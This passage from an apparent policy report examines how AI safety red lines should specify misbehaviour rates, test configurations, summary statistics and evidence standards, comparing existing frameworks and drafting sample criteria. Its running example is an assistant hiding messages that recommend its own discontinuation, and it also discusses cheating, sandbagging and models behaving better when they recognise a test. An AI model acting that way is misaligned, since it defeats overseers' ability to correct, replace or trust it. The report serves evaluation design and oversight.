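Whichever limit a developer accepts, the written criterion must be clear enough that two testers would apply it in the same way. It must state at least a rate, the configurations it covers, how to summarize the rates across them (such as by the maximum or the average), and how much evidence is enough. None of the best-known texts on red lines and safety thresholds includes all four.

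### What existing texts specify

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for developers of the most advanced AI models. It asks these developers to define measurable tiers for each serious risk. The tiers must refer to capabilities and may also refer to propensities. The chapter lists ten propensities, including "lawlessness" and colluding with other AI systems, but gives no rate for any of them.

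The chapter is more specific about configurations. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out behavior as the attackers in the relevant risk scenario, and must match the tools and scaffolds the developer expects people to use. Together these requirements roughly describe a reachable set. The chapter also requires a safety margin for "under-elicitation", which is close to what this report calls search shortfall, but does not specify how large the margin should be.

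The chapter calls for valid and reproducible tests but sets no sample size or error rate. Developers must give the EU's AI Office at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, along with any transcript that matters to understanding the risk. Five random samples reveal little about how often a model misbehaves. If it misbehaves in 16% of runs, five random runs will include no misbehavior 42% of the time.

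The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign run by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, began at the United Nations in September 2025. It asks governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. It defines these as prohibitions on uses or behaviors too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances", which sounds like a worst-case limit of zero. But its example on self-replication limits a capability, because it would ban systems "capable of" copying themselves without authorization, even if they never did so.

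The campaign deliberately doesn't endorse any specific red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. It therefore doesn't specify rates, test setups or standards of evidence. But it wants any treaty to provide for audits and an independent body to oversee them, and the auditors would need to know what to measure.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies mainly on capability levels, but the company also considers a model's propensities when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. One level covers models that are stealthy enough, and aware enough of their situation, that the company can't rule out that they would undermine human control if it added no further safeguards. The company may still accept such a model if it is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" needed for significant harm.

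"Very unlikely" here describes the company's confidence that the model lacks a tendency, not how often the model acts on one. A model that misbehaves in 1% of runs has the tendency to some degree, and the framework does not specify what degree would count. The framework calls for testing with scaffolds like those people will probably build, but it does not specify how to summarize results across configurations, and by its own account its assessments often involve subjective analysis. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes assessments against the capability levels and a separate alignment assessment that covers cheating and overreach.

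The Shanghai AI Laboratory does use numbers in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), where red lines mark intolerable outcomes and yellow lines give early warning. A model crosses the yellow line for persuasion if it moves the listener's opinion in the intended direction in more than 60% of conversations. The laboratory recruited 8,913 participants and instructed models to change people's minds on nine topics, such as nuclear energy. It averaged each model's success rate over all conversations.

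The line gives a rate and a summary, but it does not specify whether the listener is a human or an AI model. GPT-4o succeeded in 43.5% of conversations with human listeners, well below the line, and in 89.5% when another AI model, o4-mini, played the listener. The laboratory placed most models in the yellow zone and attributed this to their influence on humans, although only one of the ten models tested on humans, Claude 4 Sonnet, exceeded 60%.

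The criterion also has no rule for how much evidence is needed to conclude that a model is over the line. If the ten models had equal shares of the conversations, each had about 2,700, which gives a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. Claude 4 Sonnet's 63.1% is then clearly over the line, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 58.3%, could have a true rate on either side of it.

A criterion can also state its numbers wrongly. The laboratory set another yellow line for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. A model crosses it if its safety score is below 0.4, but the printed formula cannot produce a score below about 0.85, so a tester who followed it would pass every model. This is probably a mistake, since the laboratory describes two models as close to the threshold. A worked example beside the formula would have exposed the problem.

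For its red line on deception, the laboratory argues that experts must judge the context instead of relying on scores alone. That is sensible for a line about intentions, but it means a developer cannot predict their verdict. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated five of the seven risk areas and tested newer models in version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. The overview table in the 2025 edition gave nearly every risk a zone, while the version 1.5 table only describes the experiments.

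Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of a security startup's tests, contains no red lines but describes its main measure of cheating more precisely than any of these texts. Its caption, "Share of runs in which the agent cheated, mean of 25 scenarios", gives the unit, the number of scenarios and the summary statistic.

The caption also makes it clear that the number doesn't show the rate in each scenario, so a reader who wanted the worst case would know to ask for the 25 separate rates. In December 2026, the tracker gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a cheating rate of 0.8%. A model could get that score by cheating in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or by cheating in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%, which a model could get by cheating in every run of two scenarios and never in the rest.

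### Clinical trials and benchmarks as models

Drug regulators had a similar problem with vague targets. In 2019, the international body behind the QT guideline published ICH E9(R1), an addendum on clinical trial statistics. Under the addendum, researchers should define the estimand, the quantity they want to estimate, before choosing a method of analysis. The definition has five parts: the treatments compared, the patients, the outcome measured for each patient, the summary that compares groups, and how to handle events that interrupt or complicate treatment.

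The last part is the least obvious. Suppose some patients in a painkiller trial take a second, stronger drug. Researchers could count their pain scores as usual, estimate what the scores would have been without the second drug, or treat its use as a failure of the painkiller. Each choice measures a different effect, and the same data can make the painkiller look good or bad depending on which one they use.

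AI tests also have interruptions. Suppose that in 1,000 runs, an assistant hides a message in 40 and stops to ask the user what to do in another 300. If the tester counts those 300 as good runs, the misbehavior rate is 4%. If the tester drops them, it is 5.7% (40 of 700). If the tester counts them as misbehavior, as *Propensity Inference* did with requests for clarification in one environment, it is 34%. Under a 5% limit, whether the assistant passes depends on this choice, which testers often make after seeing the data.

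A criterion could also follow NIST's report on evaluation statistics, AI 800-3, which distinguishes between a fixed benchmark and the wider population of similar questions. Gray Swan's mean describes 25 particular scenarios, so it would need a wider margin of error if used as an estimate for all similar scenarios.

NIST also shows that equal averages can hide different patterns of error. A set of models averaged about 83% on each of two groups of questions, one about reading small tables and one about judging logical arguments. On the table questions, the models were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same question, but their accuracy varied more between questions, so their errors were more concentrated in particular questions.

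The statistical method NIST demonstrates separates these two sources of variation. Applied to misbehavior, it could help show whether a 5% average comes from rates near 5% everywhere or from high rates in a few places. But such methods usually assume the differences follow a bell curve. That assumption would fit world B badly, because 199 of its configurations have a misbehavior rate of 2% and one has a rate of 30%.

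### What a complete criterion names

"The assistant must not hide messages recommending its discontinuation in more than 5% of runs" sounds precise, but two honest testers could reach opposite verdicts on the same model. A complete version would settle eight points:

1. **Behavior and judge.** The assistant hides a message if it deletes it, archives it or leaves it out of the daily summary without an instruction to do so. A named model judges each run using published instructions, and people check a sample of both flagged and unflagged runs from any configuration that decides the result.
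2. **Reachable set.** The limit covers every system prompt, email system and temperature that customers can choose, but excludes instructions to hide such messages.
3. **Run.** One run is a simulated working day, ending with the daily summary. A request for clarification counts as good behavior, and the tester repeats any run in which the software crashes.
4. **Summary over configurations.** This is the maximum, a quantile or the mean. A mean also needs weights, such as each configuration's share of real use.
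5. **Limit.** Here it is 5%.
6. **Search method and budget.** The criterion either fixes how testers choose configurations and how many runs they do, or leaves them free and requires them to disclose both.
7. **Error control.** The criterion sets how often a test may wrongly find a crossing and how often it may wrongly find compliance. It also decides what happens when the evidence supports neither.
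8. **Untested configurations.** A verdict may cover only the configurations on a list, a stated share of use, or whatever a given search would find.

The unit in the third point can change a result as much as the limit does. Gray Swan reports that 2.8% of the 5.7 million messages in its red-teaming contests broke through a model's safeguards, but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26%, succeeded at least once. The same results would meet a 5% limit per message and far exceed a 5% limit per attacker.

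The eighth point is easy to leave out because it produces no number. Without it, people may take "passed under 200 configurations" to mean "safe under all configurations". A random sample from real use can support a claim about most of that use, but a sample chosen for convenience supports no claim beyond the 200 configurations tested.

### Three versions of the same red line

The three criteria below all start from "misbehaves in more than 5% of runs" and use the above definitions of the behavior, the judge and a run. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the reachable set contains 200 listed configurations, all equally common in use. Each verdict has at most about a 5% chance of being wrong.

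A worst-case criterion could read:

> The assistant may not hide such a message in more than 5% of runs under any of the 200 listed configurations. Testers may search by any method, and then choose one configuration for 50 fresh runs. If the assistant hides such a message in at least 6 of these, the model has crossed the line. To show compliance, a developer must run each configuration 1,000 times and find no more than 38 runs with a hidden message under any of them. If the evidence supports neither verdict, the developer may not release the model. The verdict does not apply to configurations outside the list.

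When it is unclear whether a model crosses a red line, a regulator could allow its release until someone proves that it does, instead of banning release. This would favor developers whose models nobody has tested much.

A search-procedure criterion could read:

> A search picks 100 of the listed configurations at random, runs each 50 times and returns the one in which the model misbehaved most often. The true misbehavior rate of the returned configuration, averaged over repeated searches, must not exceed 5%. Testers repeat the search 100 times and give each returned configuration 50 fresh runs. The model has crossed the line if the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit for the average misbehavior rate in the fresh runs is above 5%, and complies if the corresponding upper limit is below 5%. If neither is true, testers run more searches. The verdict applies only to this search and budget.

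An average-rate criterion could read:

> When customers use the assistant, it may hide such a message in no more than 5% of runs. Testers draw 1,000 sessions at random from the latest full month, including business accounts, and replay each one once. They conclude that the assistant crossed the line if at least 63 runs are bad, and that it complied if 38 or fewer are. If the number is between these, they draw a larger new sample. The verdict applies to use similar to that month's, and does not establish a limit on the rate under any single configuration.

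The table applies a 5% limit to both worlds. In world A, all 200 configurations have a true rate of 2%. The last row shows what would happen if the criterion used the raw result of a search over all 200 configurations, with 50 runs each.

| Quantity limited to 5% | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case rate | 2%, complies | 30%, crosses |
| Search-procedure rate, 100 configurations | 2%, complies | 16%, crosses |
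| Search-procedure rate, 20 configurations | 2%, complies | 4.8%, complies |
| Average rate | 2%, complies | 2.14%, complies |
| Raw reported maximum | 9.1% on average, almost always "crosses" | 30% on average, "crosses" |

World A complies under every criterion except the raw maximum. World B passes or fails depending on the criterion, and further testing would not resolve the disagreement, because the criteria limit different things. Under the search-procedure criterion, the verdict also depends on the search budget. World B complies if each search covers 21 configurations and crosses the red line if it covers 22, so a criterion that named the search method but not the budget would leave the verdict undetermined.

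These verdicts assume the true rates are known, and a real test may not reach them. With 20 configurations per search, world B's rate of 4.8% is so close to the limit that 100 searches would usually not show which side of the limit it is on. The worst-case test does better. In world B, searching all 200 configurations and then retesting would prove the crossing almost every time. World A would pass the compliance test about 98% of the time.

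The tests also require different numbers of runs. The average-rate test takes 1,000, while proving worst-case compliance takes 200,000. The search-procedure test takes 500,000 for the searches alone, which makes no sense when testers could check all 200 configurations. It becomes useful when the reachable set is too large to list, because testers can repeat a search of fixed size however many configurations there are.

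A 5% limit is also weak for an average. If regulators set the average limit at 0.01%, as in the earlier example of a paired red line, the average in both worlds would be about 200 times the limit.

### The reported maximum as a trigger

The last row of the table shows the main reason not to use the raw reported maximum in the criterion. If the criterion used it, a model like the one in world A could pass or fail depending on how many configurations its developer tested and how many times it ran each.

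A regulator could control false alarms by fixing the size of the search and raising the threshold, but the test would then miss many moderate violations. The regulator would do better to treat a high count as a reason to run the configuration again.

A trigger can be much more sensitive than a verdict because a false alarm leads only to a short retest. Retesting a configuration 50 times adds just 0.5% to the original search of 10,000 runs. If three bad runs in 50 are enough to make a configuration a candidate, one with a true rate of 15% will qualify about 99% of the time, compared with 48% if the tester requires eight. Several configurations will often pass a low trigger, about 16 in world A. The tester can retest only the one with the highest count, or retest several and require more bad runs from each.

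The team that found 8 bad runs in 50 should therefore treat its 16% as a trigger for a retest. If a short retest does not prove that the red line was crossed, a longer one may be worthwhile. The team should still publish the 16%, with the number of configurations and runs, so that others can judge how surprising it is.

The criterion also needs a rule for developers that refuse a retest. Otherwise a developer could keep any alarming result provisional by withdrawing access to the model. One option is to count the original result as crossing the red line if the developer does not allow a retest within a set period. This loses some statistical accuracy, but only in cases where the developer has prevented a better test.

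### Whether a fully specified test is easier to game

A precise criterion gives developers a specific target to train for. If they know which 200 configurations a tester will use, they can train the model to behave well in those without changing its behavior in others.

There is good reason to keep the individual test items secret, and a criterion can be complete without listing them. It can state the rule for drawing configurations, such as "any system prompt that a customer has saved", and leave the draw until the day of the test. Driving tests are similar in that learners know the rules of the road and the pass mark but not always the route. Gray Swan publishes its results but keeps its benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data.

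If some test items become public, testers can compare the model's results on them with its results on new items drawn by the same rule. Suppose a model hides messages in 2 of 1,000 runs under published configurations and in 70 of 1,000 under new ones. That gap is too large to be chance, so the developer has probably trained on the published items, deliberately or not. In NIST's terms, the model does well on the benchmark but badly on the wider population, and the criterion should refer to the population.

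The search-procedure criterion is the easiest of the three to game because it specifies the search in advance. The worst-case criterion leaves the search open, so an outside tester can use an unpublished method or submit a configuration that a customer found by accident. Only the retest has to follow fixed rules.

A vague criterion makes gaming even easier because the developer can choose its meaning after seeing the results. In world B, the developer could report the average rate of 2.14%. It could search 20 random configurations, which would miss the bad one 90% of the time, and report that a retest found about 2%. It could count interrupted runs whichever way gave the lowest rate. All of these reports would be true, and a reader would have no basis for objecting.

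Developers may have their best opportunity to bias the result before testing starts, when someone writes the criterion. Under the EU's code, they define and justify their own risk tiers. A developer that knew its assistant hid messages when using one email system could leave that system out of the reachable set. An outside reviewer should therefore approve the set, and the developer should have to block whatever the set excludes.

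Some models may also recognize that they are being tested and behave better because of it. The European Commission asks developers to minimize the risk that models deceive their testers, but more precise wording in a criterion cannot prevent such deception. A criterion can require the developer to compare the misbehavior rate in tests with the rate in monitored use after release. A much higher rate in real use would show that the test was unreliable, although customers would already be using the model by then.
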